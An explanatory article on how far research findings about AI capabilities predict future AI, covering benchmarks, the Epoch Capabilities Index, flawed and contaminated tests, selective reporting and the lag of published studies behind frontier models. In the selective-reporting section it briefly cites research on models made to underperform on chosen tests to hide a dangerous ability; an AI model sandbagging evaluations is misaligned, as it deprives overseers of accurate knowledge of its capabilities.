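# Research Findings on AI Capabilities as Evidence of What AI Will Do Next

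## What a research finding can say about future AI

Research findings on AI capabilities are published results about what AI systems can or cannot do, or about what happens when people use them. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit of the academic literature, found 18,574 papers dated between January 2022 and April 2026 that evaluate large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT.

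How well a research finding predicts future AI depends on the kind of result and on how much the reader wants to predict from it. Many readers take papers on AI capabilities as forecasts as well as news. They reason that if a system in a laboratory can do something now, most systems will do it soon and ordinary people will be using it a few years later.

### Basic terms

A generative model is a computer program that learns patterns from existing data and produces new text, images, audio or other content. The model is only part of the product that people use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a review of evidence published before December 2025, gives the example of OpenAI's model GPT-5 and the product ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. A study may test the model or the product, and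 the results can differ.

A frontier model is one of the most capable models available at a given date. Developers release new ones every few weeks or months, so by 2026 a paper on a 2024 frontier model describes a model well behind the best.

Researchers usually compare models with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models all score near the maximum and researchers can no longer use the test to tell them apart.

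The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a way around this. It gives each model a single score, which Epoch AI's *Overview* describes as a combination of results from 41 benchmarks. Not every model has taken every test, so Epoch AI works out how hard the benchmarks are relative to one another from the models that have taken several of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, compares the approach to item response theory, a method from educational testing that puts students on one scale even when they sat different exams. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is

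expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is a slope that sets how sharply scores climb as capability passes difficulty. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from the company Anthropic, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

How much a benchmark score rises depends on the benchmark's slope as well as the model's gain in ability. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty in the index, 145.4, but as a model's ECI goes from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI and only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML. The index also includes only benchmark results, so it cannot show how a model would do in an office or a clinic.

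Elicitation covers the prompts, tools, reasoning settings and surrounding software that testers use to draw performance out of a model, and it can affect results more than the choice of model. Gringras and Salahshoor cite work by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in which changing the elicitation affected results on certain tasks much more than changing the model version did.

### Five kinds of finding

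In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, under competition-like conditions, which is a gold-medal score. This result is a demonstration, meaning that a system did a task at least once under stated conditions. A reader may conclude that similar systems can do the task and that other developers will probably manage it too. The demonstration does not show how often the system succeeds or at what cost. OpenAI's model was experimental and not available to the public at the time.

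A benchmark score shows how a model compares with others, and a series of dated scores shows the trend. FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems, the hardest of which can take leading mathematicians days. When it came out in 2024, the best systems solved under 2% of the problems. In Epoch AI's own tests, GPT-5 solved about 25% the following year. A series like that is a reason to expect the next models to score higher. It is much weaker evidence about work outside the test. Bengio and colleagues point out that a score of 90% on a programming benchmark does not imply that a model can build working software applications.

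A failure finding is a result showing that the tested systems could not do a task or had a particular fault. For example, adding irrelevant information to a mathematics problem can significantly reduce a model's accuracy. This is a practical warning for people using the tested models, but only a hypothesis about later models, which has to be tested again.

Some papers report a new technique for building or running models. Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) let a model they named s1 use more computing time on each answer, and its results improved substantially on competition mathematics and PhD-level science questions. Such a technique can suggest what future models might do that no current product can, because developers may build it into them. The forecast depends on whether the method works at larger scale and whether developers adopt it. Bengio and colleagues found that the general approach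 of using more computing time on answers had become widespread across developers by the end of 2025.

The remaining kind of finding comes from experiments that compare people working with and without AI. *Generative AI for Economic Research* (Korinek, 2023) cites an experiment by Peng and colleagues in which programmers using GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, finished coding tasks 56% faster. A later study described by Bengio and colleagues found that experienced programmers were 19% slower on complex tasks when they used AI, though they believed it was speeding them up. These results are compatible because the people and tasks were different. Of the five kinds of finding, such experiments give the most direct evidence of usefulness, but they support forecasts only for similar people doing similar work with similar tools. The model's own accuracy is not a substitute for these experiments,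 because it does not reliably predict how well a person and the model perform together.

### Why a success and a failure carry different weight

One sound case is enough to show that AI can do a task, and a later failure by another system doesn't change that. A claim that AI cannot do the task covers every model and every way of running it, and nobody can test all of those. CeSIA's *Limitations*, a textbook section from a French AI safety centre, calls this a fundamental asymmetry because evaluations can confirm that a capability is present but cannot conclusively prove that it is absent. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) treats test results as lower bounds for the same reason. Security measures must cover at least what a model has demonstrated, and evaluators cannot be certain how much more it could do.

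Failures also have more possible causes unrelated to a model's ability than successes do. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists three: an accident in how the model generated its answer, ambiguous wording in the question, and a scoring program that misread the reply. The paper therefore treats a single failed item as an observation and counts failures as a weakness only when they are consistent across many items of similar structure.

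Even a consistent failure applies only to the models tested and the elicitation methods used. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate this with an invented but typical study. Researchers test GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, on clinical diagnosis, without worked examples, tools, web search or a reasoning mode. It does badly, and the abstract concludes that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A newspaper shortens this to "AI fails at clinical diagnosis", and a doctor reasonably believes the headline. Nobody has behaved badly, but the abstract's conclusion and the headline both leave out which model was tested and how.

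Several small handicaps can combine into a large one. In the same paper's example, if each of nine aspects of a test set-up lets a model show 95% of what it can do, the model shows only 63% overall (0.95 to the ninth power). At 90% each, it shows 39%. This calculation assumes the nine aspects are independent, but according to the paper, one can compensate for another in practice.

The asymmetry favours only sound demonstrations, and a model that has memorised the test questions from its training data has demonstrated very little. Failure findings also still have some value. Gringras and Salahshoor write that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". Every current model may share an old model's failure, and only a new test can settle whether they do. A fault that appears in many models under good elicitation is decent evidence about the next generation.

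A finding that AI fails at a task may not hold for later systems. *GPT-ology, Computational Models, Silicon Sampling* (2024), a review of language models in cognitive science, asked whether conclusions about a model still hold after developers replace it. Mark Finlayson, a computer scientist at Florida International University, said in Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) that somebody else's system may outperform or invalidate a result the week after a researcher publishes it.

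### Korinek's claim

Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, used his 2023 guide to generative AI in the *Journal of Economic Literature* to make a clear early case for treating present capabilities as a forecast. He advised researchers to follow current capabilities closely, including experimental ones, because doing so "foreshadows what future generations of generative AI systems will be able to do".

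He gave two reasons. The computing power that developers used to train leading language models had been doubling about every six months, with rapid gains in capability, and there was widespread anticipation that the advances would continue. The link between computing power and capability came from scaling laws, fitted formulas that relate a model's error to its size and its training data. The version Korinek quotes, from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), is

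L ≈ A·N^(−0.34) + B·D^(−0.28)

Here L measures how badly the model predicts text, N is the number of adjustable values inside it, D is now the amount of training data, and A and B are constants. Making the model ten times larger shrinks the first term to about 46% of its previous value, and using ten times the data shrinks the second to about 52%. More computing power makes both possible, so error should keep falling as computing power grows.

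The formula predicts error rather than abilities. Korinek writes that some abilities are missing from smaller models and appear suddenly once the error falls past a threshold, surprising even the people who built the system. Others go undiscovered in models already released, which he calls a "capabilities overhang". A list of what today's models can do will therefore leave out some of what future models can do. More thorough testing may recover some of the missing information. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, thinks elicitation experiments are a promising proxy for future capabilities, but it is still investigating this.

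Later results offer a small check on Korinek's article. In September 2023 he described mathematical derivation as an ability that was just starting to emerge, and the Olympiad results followed in less than two years. He listed intricate multistep reasoning among the models' difficulties, and his later update of the guide puts new reasoning capabilities first among the advances it covers. He also called invented facts an inherent characteristic of language models, and Bengio and colleagues still counted them among the main limitations at the end of 2025. The emerging ability grew, while one of the two weaknesses eased and the other persisted. A reader in 2023 could not have used the argument from computing power to predict which weakness would ease.

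The first of Korinek's reasons has held up reasonably well. Doubling every six months means fourfold growth a year, and Bengio and colleagues put recent growth for the largest training runs at about fivefold. They add that more of the improvement now comes from further training after the main run and from extra computing time when a model is used. Korinek was right about the direction, but part of the progress came from methods his formula does not describe.

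### From one result to widespread use

Korinek's reasons concern what future systems will be able to do. Readers often want to know more than that, and every further step needs its own evidence. To get from a published result to a change in ordinary life, six things have to be true:

1. The result is sound, so that the test measured what the paper claims.
2. It describes current models. Academic studies often test models that trail the best ones available.
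3. It survives newer models.
4. Performance rises to a useful level.
5. That performance holds in real work, with messy inputs and real users.
6. Use of it spreads.

Research findings can be poor guides to future AI for different reasons, depending on the kind of finding. Later models usually keep the abilities of earlier ones, so a sound demonstration that a model can do a task will probably still hold after the next release. It is less certain that models will do the task reliably, that they will manage it in real work, or that people will adopt them for it. A finding that models fail at a task is less secure, because a single new model can overturn it. An experiment with users gives evidence closer to real work, but the model it tested will still become outdated.

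The steps support three different forecasts. "Possible" means that some system will do the task under some conditions, which takes only the first three steps. "Useful" means that a system does it well and cheaply enough in practice to be worth having, which also takes the next two. "Common" means that many people or organisations use it, which takes all six. Suppose, for illustration, that each step has an 80% chance of holding if the earlier ones hold. The forecast of "possible" then has a 51% chance of coming true, and the forecast of "common" has a 26% chance.

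Medical diagnosis shows that AI can be capable of a task before it is reliable enough to use, and that adoption can take years longer. In some simulated settings, AI systems have diagnosed more accurately than doctors. But Bengio and colleagues judged at the end of 2025 that such systems lacked the reliability and consistency for real clinical use. They report that even after a healthcare AI system matches human accuracy in research, regulatory approval, integration into clinics and training for doctors often take another three to five years. AI coding assistants faced fewer obstacles and reached widespread use among software developers within one to four years of release.

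How well a system must perform to be useful also depends on how it is used. Korinek writes that he would never hire a human assistant who made basic logical errors with great confidence, yet he found it worthwhile to work with language models that did the same. They answered instantly, cost almost nothing, and handled jobs too small to give to a person. Where the user can check an answer quickly and a mistake does little harm, a fairly unreliable system can already be useful and even common, but the same error rate would keep it out of a hospital.

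## Whether the reported result is sound

A benchmark score can mislead even before anyone extrapolates from it. The marking may be wrong, or the questions may have been in the model's training data. The questions may test something other than the ability the benchmark is named for, or there may be too few of them to give a reliable score. A developer may also have published only its best results. Some of these faults raise scores and others lower them.

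### Wrong answers and broken tests

Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the FrontierMath problems, but many still contained mistakes. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, the share rose to 42%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that 135 of the original 350 problems were corrected and 12 were removed in June 2026.

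Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores on the corrected version were higher across the board and that the ranking of models stayed similar. The errors had made models look worse at mathematics than they were. If every error had caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, a perfect model could have scored only 58%. GPT-5's score of about 25% comes from the uncorrected version, so it is probably too low. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the corrected version at its launch with 87% on the main set of problems. The difference between that score and GPT-5's reflects the corrections as well as improvements in the models.

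SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, had a similar problem. OpenAI made it in 2024 from an older benchmark whose tasks come from 12 public software projects. The model receives a project's code and a description of a fault in it, then writes a fix. It succeeds only if the changed code passes every hidden test. Some tests in the older benchmark were unfair, so three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500.

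Over six months the best score on those 500 problems rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tests. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports OpenAI's audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). In 49 cases the tests required details that a correct fix did not need. One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. In 26 cases the tests checked for features that the description left out. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

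The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that were hard for o3. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark. A model that solved all the others would score 83.6%, barely above the best result at the time. Scores may therefore have risen slowly because few sound problems were left to solve, though the slow gains looked like a sign that AI coding was levelling off.

OpenAI selected problems that a model had failed, so its audit was poorly suited to finding tests that are too easy to pass. Such tests also exist. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of the software projects to review fixes that had passed, and they would have rejected many of them. Epoch AI once described the benchmark's error rate as relatively low, but its *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

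### Finding the faulty questions

Reviewing every question by hand is too expensive for a benchmark with thousands of them. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) describes a statistical method, developed at Stanford University, for choosing which questions experts should check.

The method starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each question, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Researchers usually summarise a model by the average of its row. Truong and colleagues show that if this average captures all the information in the table about a model's ability, the chance of a correct answer must follow the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index with the slope fixed at 1. Stronger models then do better on every question, so models that get one question right should tend to get the others right too. They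 check this with three statistics, two that compare a question with the other questions and one that compares it with the total score. If strong models tend to miss a question that weak models get right, the statistics turn negative and the researchers send the question to the experts.

The researchers applied the method to nine benchmarks, and experts read the 50 most suspicious questions in each. In the benchmark where the method worked best, 42 of the 50 (84%) were faulty.

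One of the nine was GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. An earlier review had found about 5% of its questions invalid. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, ranked third from the bottom before correction and second from the top afterward. The best models score close to the maximum on GSM8K, so a few questions can change their rankings this much.

Human reviewers found about 30 of the first 100 questions in GSM8K invalid, and 93% of those were marking errors caused by the format of the answer. In one problem, the scoring program accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00". Models differ in how they write their answers, so a program that is strict about format penalises some far more than others. This may be why correction changed the ranking on GSM8K but left it much the same on FrontierMath.

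The method assumes that a benchmark tests a single ability, so a sound question that calls for a different skill can look faulty. It also needs results from many different models, and the researchers recommend 60 to 80 from at least ten organisations. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) argue in *Auditing the Audit* that another kind of audit, in which researchers alter the questions and measure how scores change, is fragile.

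Even a university's own news article can misreport a sound finding. Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025) reported that as many as one in twenty benchmarks are invalid, but the 5% in the paper refers to questions within GSM8K. The article also gave 84% as the precision across all nine benchmarks, although it was the highest of the nine results.

### Questions seen in training

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes a benchmark's questions or answers. The model can then score well from memory. Developers train models on huge amounts of public text and code, so contamination can happen by accident.

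To check SWE-bench Verified for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models for up to 15 turns per problem. All three reproduced details they should not have known. GPT-5.2 wrote the exact code change from the official solution after seeing a fragment of the problem description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recalled a problem's text and solution from little more than its identification number.

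This kind of memory can let a model pass a broken test. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. One required a setting called "edit_only", which the problem description did not ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that a later version of the software had introduced this setting, and added it. On a test of 500 problems, 31 successes add 6.2 percentage points to the score.

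Contamination therefore raised scores on SWE-bench Verified, while broken tests lowered them. A score of 80.9% could belong to a model that can fix more than 80.9% of such faults but lost points to bad tests, or to a weaker model that remembered some of the answers. We can't tell which from the score alone, and OpenAI's audit does not quantify the total effect of contamination. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where its checks found fewer and milder cases of contamination. It later audited SWE-bench Pro too, after frontier models' pass rate on the 731 public problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

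The best check for contamination is to write new questions of the same kind and see whether scores fall. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, cite such a test on GSM8K, in which performance dropped significantly, and conclude that contamination has probably contributed to rising scores on that benchmark. They also describe a slower form of the problem. When many researchers try to improve on the same benchmark, they keep the techniques that happen to suit it, so scores rise faster than general ability even if no model has seen the questions.

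Keeping a benchmark's questions secret reduces the risk that models have trained on them. Epoch AI has published only 12 of the FrontierMath problems. But OpenAI paid for the benchmark's development and has exclusive access to part of it. This gives outsiders a reason to prefer results on the problems OpenAI has not seen, though it is not evidence that OpenAI trained on the others.

### What the test measures

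A test has construct validity if its scores are good evidence about the ability it claims to measure. A benchmark can lack construct validity even if its answers are correct and its questions are secret. For example, Epoch AI concludes that SWE-bench Verified, which is often described as a test of software engineering, tests whether AI can make simple changes to existing code. Experienced engineers estimated that 39% of its problems would take under 15 minutes to fix, 52% would take between 15 minutes and an hour, and only three problems would take more than four hours.

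Bean and colleagues, a team led from the University of Oxford, carried out the largest review of this problem in language-model benchmarks. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model removed the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 522. Twenty-nine experts read these and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. They recorded what each benchmark was meant to measure, what tasks it used, how it scored the answers and what its creators claimed.

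| Feature of the benchmark | Share |
|---|---|
| Defines the ability it measures | 78.2% |
| Gives some evidence that it measures that ability | 53.4% |
| Scores at least some answers by exact match | 81.3% |
| Reports uncertainty or uses a statistical test to compare models | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Nearly every paper had a weakness in at least one area. Even when a paper defined the ability it tested, the definition was contested in 47.8% of cases. "Harmlessness", for example, has no agreed meaning. Two benchmarks described as tests of reasoning may therefore measure different things, so a high score on one need not predict a high score on the other.

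Some tests also measure extra skills by accident. About a fifth of the benchmarks require answers in a particular format, which can be hard for a model, so a low score may reflect bad formatting. The choice of questions can distort results as well. A mathematics exam for students without calculators uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good result is weak evidence of how a model would do on problems with awkward numbers.

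The review has weaknesses. Two reviewers independently read a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement was moderate (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, which developers often cite when they launch a model. Its counts describe academic practice up to 2024. A benchmark with missing evidence may also still be a good one. Bean and colleagues judged GSM8K generally valid for school mathematics and questioned only its use as evidence about logical reasoning in general.

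### Small samples

Suppose a model solves 15 of 50 tasks, a score of 30%. The 50 tasks are a sample from all the similar tasks that the researchers could have chosen, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different score. The usual formula for the standard error, which measures the typical size of this variation, is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.3 × 0.7/50) ≈ 0.065

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, so it runs from about 17% to 43%. The Wilson interval, which is more accurate for small samples, runs from 19% to 44%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true success rate about 95% of the time.

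Now suppose the developer releases a new model that solves 20 of 50 comparable tasks and announces a gain of ten points. Both scores are uncertain, so the uncertainty of the difference is larger than that of either score:

SE of the difference = √(0.3 × 0.7/50 + 0.4 × 0.6/50) ≈ 0.095

The 95% interval for the gain runs from a loss of about 9 points to a gain of about 29, so the new model may be much better or slightly worse. If the two percentages stayed the same, each model would have to be tested on about 173 tasks before the interval excluded zero.

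Giving both models the same tasks helps researchers compare them task by task, but 50 tasks are still few. If the new model solved all 15 tasks the old one solved and five more, the two models would differ on only five tasks. If the models were equally good, all five differences would favor the same model about one time in 16, so the result would not meet the usual standard of one in 20.

Samples of this size are common among the hardest tests. The top tier of FrontierMath has 43 problems, so each one is worth 2.3 points. A lead of two or three points on a test this small is no reason to expect the leading model to do better on other problems. A rise from 5% to 88% is far too big to be sampling error, although faulty questions or contamination could still have contributed to it.

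### Selective reporting

Small samples are more misleading when a developer can choose which results to publish. Suppose a new model and an old one each have a 30% chance of solving any task. On 50 tasks, the new model will score at least ten points higher about one time in six. If the developer runs ten separate benchmarks of this size, it has a better than 80% chance of finding at least one such gain. Publishing only that result would mislead readers, even if the developer reported it truthfully.

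Developers have wide freedom to choose which benchmarks they report. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, found that 11 developers highlighted 231 benchmarks when they announced 139 models in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one announcement, so readers often cannot compare a new model with its rivals on the tests its developer chose to show. Developers also describe the same benchmark as a test of different abilities.

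These figures do not prove that developers hid bad results. A new benchmark starts with few users, and a specialised model needs specialised tests. The study also covered only launch announcements, and the longer technical documents may contain more results. But developers plainly have an incentive to hide bad results. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, reviews about 110 publications on the faults of benchmarks and lists misaligned incentives and the gaming of results among the recurring complaints. It also cites research showing that developers can make a model underperform on chosen tests, which would help a company that wanted to hide a dangerous ability.

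Developers' own scores may also depend on settings that customers do not get. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* relays a comment by Elliot Glazer, a mathematician at Epoch AI, that OpenAI got its FrontierMath results with far longer reasoning time than was available to users. An independent tester who runs every model on the same fixed list of benchmarks avoids most of these problems, though any faults in the benchmarks still affect the results.

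### The Toner-Rodgers paper

Outsiders can find a faulty benchmark question by reading it, but they have much less to check when a study relies on private data. One widely cited example is *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, which Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an economics doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), released in late 2024. The paper described an experiment in which a large American company supposedly gave an AI tool to more than 1,000 materials scientists in its research laboratory, in random order. It reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and that patent applications rose by 39%.

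This looked like unusually strong evidence because the experiment appeared to measure real output from professional scientists over a long period, and random assignment would have ruled out the most obvious alternative explanations. Two prominent MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised the work, and newspapers and other researchers cited it before any journal had published it.

In early 2025 a computer scientist with experience in materials research questioned the paper, and Acemoglu and Autor took the concerns to MIT. After a confidential review, MIT announced in May 2025 that it had no confidence in the paper's data or findings, and asked that the paper be withdrawn from the public server hosting it. MIT did not publish the details, citing student privacy.

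The paper's design would have been excellent if the data had been reliable, so readers who judged it by its method had little reason to doubt it. Checking the result would have required access to the company's records or a second study at another company. Discrediting the paper removes one estimate of how much AI helps materials scientists, but it doesn't show that AI fails to help them. Any forecast that relied on the 44% figure needs other support.

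## How far published studies trail current models

A sound study can describe a model that better ones have since replaced. This happens mostly with evaluations of existing models, because researchers can test a model only after its release, and testing, writing and peer review then take months or years. Anyone who forecasts from such a study as if it described today's AI will start from outdated capabilities.

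### The Frontier Lag audit

Gringras and Salahshoor measured this evaluation lag across the academic literature. They registered their plan in advance and searched OpenAlex, a database of research papers, for work that mentioned language models in general or the best-known ones by name. The search returned 112,303 records. They used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to screen the titles and abstracts, and kept 18,574 papers that tested at least one named model on a practical task and reported a numerical result. They revised the audit in September 2026, and its figures differ from those in the original May version.

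They measured each paper's distance from the frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index:

gap = ECI of the best public model on the test date − ECI of the best model in the paper

If a team tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0) when Claude Opus 4.5 (149.9) was the best model available, the gap would be 7.9 points. Where a paper tested several models, the audit counted only the strongest, which gives the smallest gap. The gap could be calculated for 12,668 papers.

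The median gap was 10.45 points, and the middle half of the papers fell between 1.12 and 16.72. The median gap ranged from 3.09 points for papers on scientific reasoning to 12.63 for papers on education. About one paper in six (17.2%) tested the best model available. A gap of ten points can separate a model that fails most of ARC-AGI from one that solves most of it. The best public model gained about 12.5 points a year between March 2023 and April 2026, so the median paper's model was roughly ten months behind when it was tested.

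The gap also widened by 4.07 points with each later year of publication. Researchers were moving to better models, but about two-thirds as fast as the frontier advanced.

That yearly figure is the slope of a straight line fitted to a gap that shrank and then grew, so the gap is unlikely to grow by four points every year. The median gap was 12.63 points for papers published in 2023, 2.21 for 2024 and 14.01 for 2025 onward. Nearly every 2023 paper had tested either the best model or one exactly 12.63 points behind it, the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. By 2024 GPT-4 was the most common choice, and few models scored higher. The gap probably widened again because much stronger models came out while many researchers stayed with GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

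### Older models, cheaper models and missing settings

Gringras and Salahshoor divide the lag into three parts. The most obvious is the age of the model. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, was still the most common main model in papers published in early 2026. In 810 of the 8,775 papers from 2025, the best model tested was GPT-3.5 or older, although most of these papers named only "ChatGPT" and the auditors had to assume a version.

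Another part of the gap comes from testing a cheaper model when a stronger one from the same family is available, such as GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-4o. The audit counted a stronger sibling only if the developer released both models within 90 days of each other. In the 4,014 papers with such a sibling, the median difference was 12.63 points. That median depends heavily on the 90-day cutoff, because in 2,588 of the papers the pair was GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which the audit dated exactly 90 days apart. OpenAI's own release date for GPT-4 makes it 91 days, which excludes that pair and lowers the median to 8.54. The difference is also bound to be positive, because the comparison includes only papers for which a stronger sibling existed. The audit therefore shows that many researchers test the cheaper model, but it gives only a rough idea of how much difference this makes.

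The remaining problem is that most papers don't report all the settings they used. Many recent models can either answer at once or reason at length first, and the choice can change the result. Of 1,044 abstracts about models with a reasoning mode, 23 (2.2%) stated whether it was on. The figure for full papers was 21.2%. Of the full papers testing a model that can use tools, 5.6% stated whether it had any. Only 36 of 3,052 full papers (1.2%) reported every setting that applied to their model. A team that leaves out its settings may still have chosen good ones, but readers can't tell, and the ECI gap does not include any loss from poor settings.

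### How big the gap really is

To calculate the gap, the auditors needed to know when each test took place, but only 877 (18.4%) of the 4,757 papers whose full text they could search gave a date. For the others, they assumed that testing happened 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. The calculated gap depends heavily on this assumption.

| Assumed time from test to publication | Median gap (ECI points) | Widening per year |
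|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 14.84 | 6.03 |
| 90 days | 12.63 | 5.12 |
| 180 days | 10.45 | 4.07 |
| 270 days | 7.74 | 3.07 |
| 365 days | 3.83 | 1.83 |

For 746 papers, the auditors had both a stated test date and an ECI score, so they did not have to assume anything about timing. The median gap in these papers was 3.52 points, about a third of the headline figure. One explanation is that studies usually appear closer to a year than six months after testing, which would make the last row of the table the most accurate. Another is that teams careful enough to record the date also choose better models. The auditors could not separate these explanations. The 746 papers are also not a random sample; medical papers, for instance, gave a date far more often than coding papers did.

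The top row may be the most useful for a reader who wants to know about AI today. It counts nearly every test as if it happened on the day of publication, so it approximates how far behind the paper's model was when the paper came out. That gap is almost 15 points, which is more than a year of progress at the frontier. The 3.52 figure better reflects researchers' choice of models, because it leaves out the time they spent getting published.

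Papers that identify the model only as "ChatGPT" add more uncertainty. The auditors treated the name as GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest model it could plausibly mean. When they instead assumed the best model that ChatGPT offered to anyone at the time, the overall median fell to 2.21. Leaving those papers out gave a median of 7.49. In 189 cases where the full text named the actual model, the auditors found that the GPT-3.5 Turbo assumption had made the gap too large in 119 and too small in none. But assuming the best model is also wrong for many papers, since 46 of 75 tests run after GPT-4o came out used an older model.

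The coding also had problems. Two people independently judged which model was the main one in a sample of papers and agreed 72% of the time, below the standard set in advance. The plan required the researchers to stop and revise the procedure before going on, but they did not. They later recalculated the median using the strongest model each paper listed, which gave 10.45, and then the weakest, which gave 14.01.

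The gap stayed positive in all of these checks and on two other scales of model ability, so we can safely conclude that the typical study trails the frontier. The 10.45-point figure is much less certain, because the median ranges from about 2 to 15 points under reasonable assumptions.

### Conclusions about "AI"

The gap would do less harm if papers limited their conclusions to the models they tested. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw a conclusion about AI or language models as a class. They used a language model to read the abstracts, but it missed about a quarter of these conclusions, so they corrected its count using 231 abstracts they had also labelled by hand. Using only one of the two human coders' labels would have changed the estimate to 50.2% or 58.6%, depending on the coder. In the uncorrected data, the odds that an abstract generalises in this way rose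 by 23% a year. The researchers counted general conclusions the same way whether a team had tested ten leading models or one cheap one, although the former provides better support.

In medicine, law, education and scientific reasoning, where readers would expect a comparison with human performance, 8.9% of papers had all the faults. They tested a model at least 12 points behind, used weak or undisclosed settings, and drew a conclusion about AI in general without a human comparison. If either generalizing about AI or omitting the human comparison is enough to count as the last fault, the share rises to 36.8%.

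Gringras and Salahshoor did not find that papers with negative conclusions about AI had larger gaps than papers with positive ones, although they had expected to. The difference was −0.29 points, slightly in the other direction, with a 95% interval from −0.79 to 0.20. The expected pattern appeared among papers from 2024 and among journal articles, but papers from 2025 onward showed the reverse. A few such results are not surprising across 14 versions of the analysis.

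Studies reporting that a model passed an exam are about as likely to have used an old model as studies reporting failures, so readers can't assume that only the pessimistic studies are out of date. Current models may do better than even the favorable studies suggest. This similarity doesn't show that the reported failures would persist on newer models. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the studies, and they do not call any particular result wrong.

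### Journals, preprints and clinical trials

Journal articles trail current models by much more than preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. In the Frontier Lag audit, the median gap was 12.63 points for journal articles and 2.91 for preprints. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) found the same pattern in 40 studies that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026. The newest model in each study had been out for a median of 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints. In 35 of the 40 studies, the developer of at least one tested model had already released a successor.

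Iacono found candidate studies with an AI system's help, picked 40 for variety and coded them alone, so his medians describe those studies and may not hold for the field. Even new preprints can test only old models. Three appeared on the same day in July 2026, and the newest model tested in each was between 455 and 722 days old.

Medicine has the most detailed figures. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) covers 11,628 records from January 2023 to June 2026 in PubMed, the main index of medical research. The titles or abstracts of about half named a model whose release could be dated. For these, the average time from the model's release to the study's publication grew from about four months (1.33 quarters) to eighteen (6.08 quarters). Unlike the ECI gap, this measures time rather than ability, so a weak model released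 last week has almost no lag but may be far behind in ability. The time measure also includes the wait for publication, which the ECI gap is meant to exclude.

Some of this growth was bound to happen. Once a developer stops updating a model, the model gets one quarter older every quarter, and so does any new study that uses it. Bin Tareaf and colleagues therefore calculated how quickly the lag would have grown if researchers had kept to the mix of models they used in 2023. The answer was 0.753 quarters per quarter, against an actual rate of 0.329. The share of the ageing that researchers avoided by switching to newer models was

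1 − 0.329/0.753 ≈ 56%

To hold the lag steady they would have had to avoid all of it.

Randomised trials, in which chance decides who uses the AI tool, usually provide the strongest evidence, but they lagged furthest behind current models. Only 84 of the PubMed records were randomised trials. The median trial had tested a model released 21 months before publication, compared with 3 months for the median preprint. A doctor who waits for rigorous evidence will usually get results for a model that developers have since replaced.

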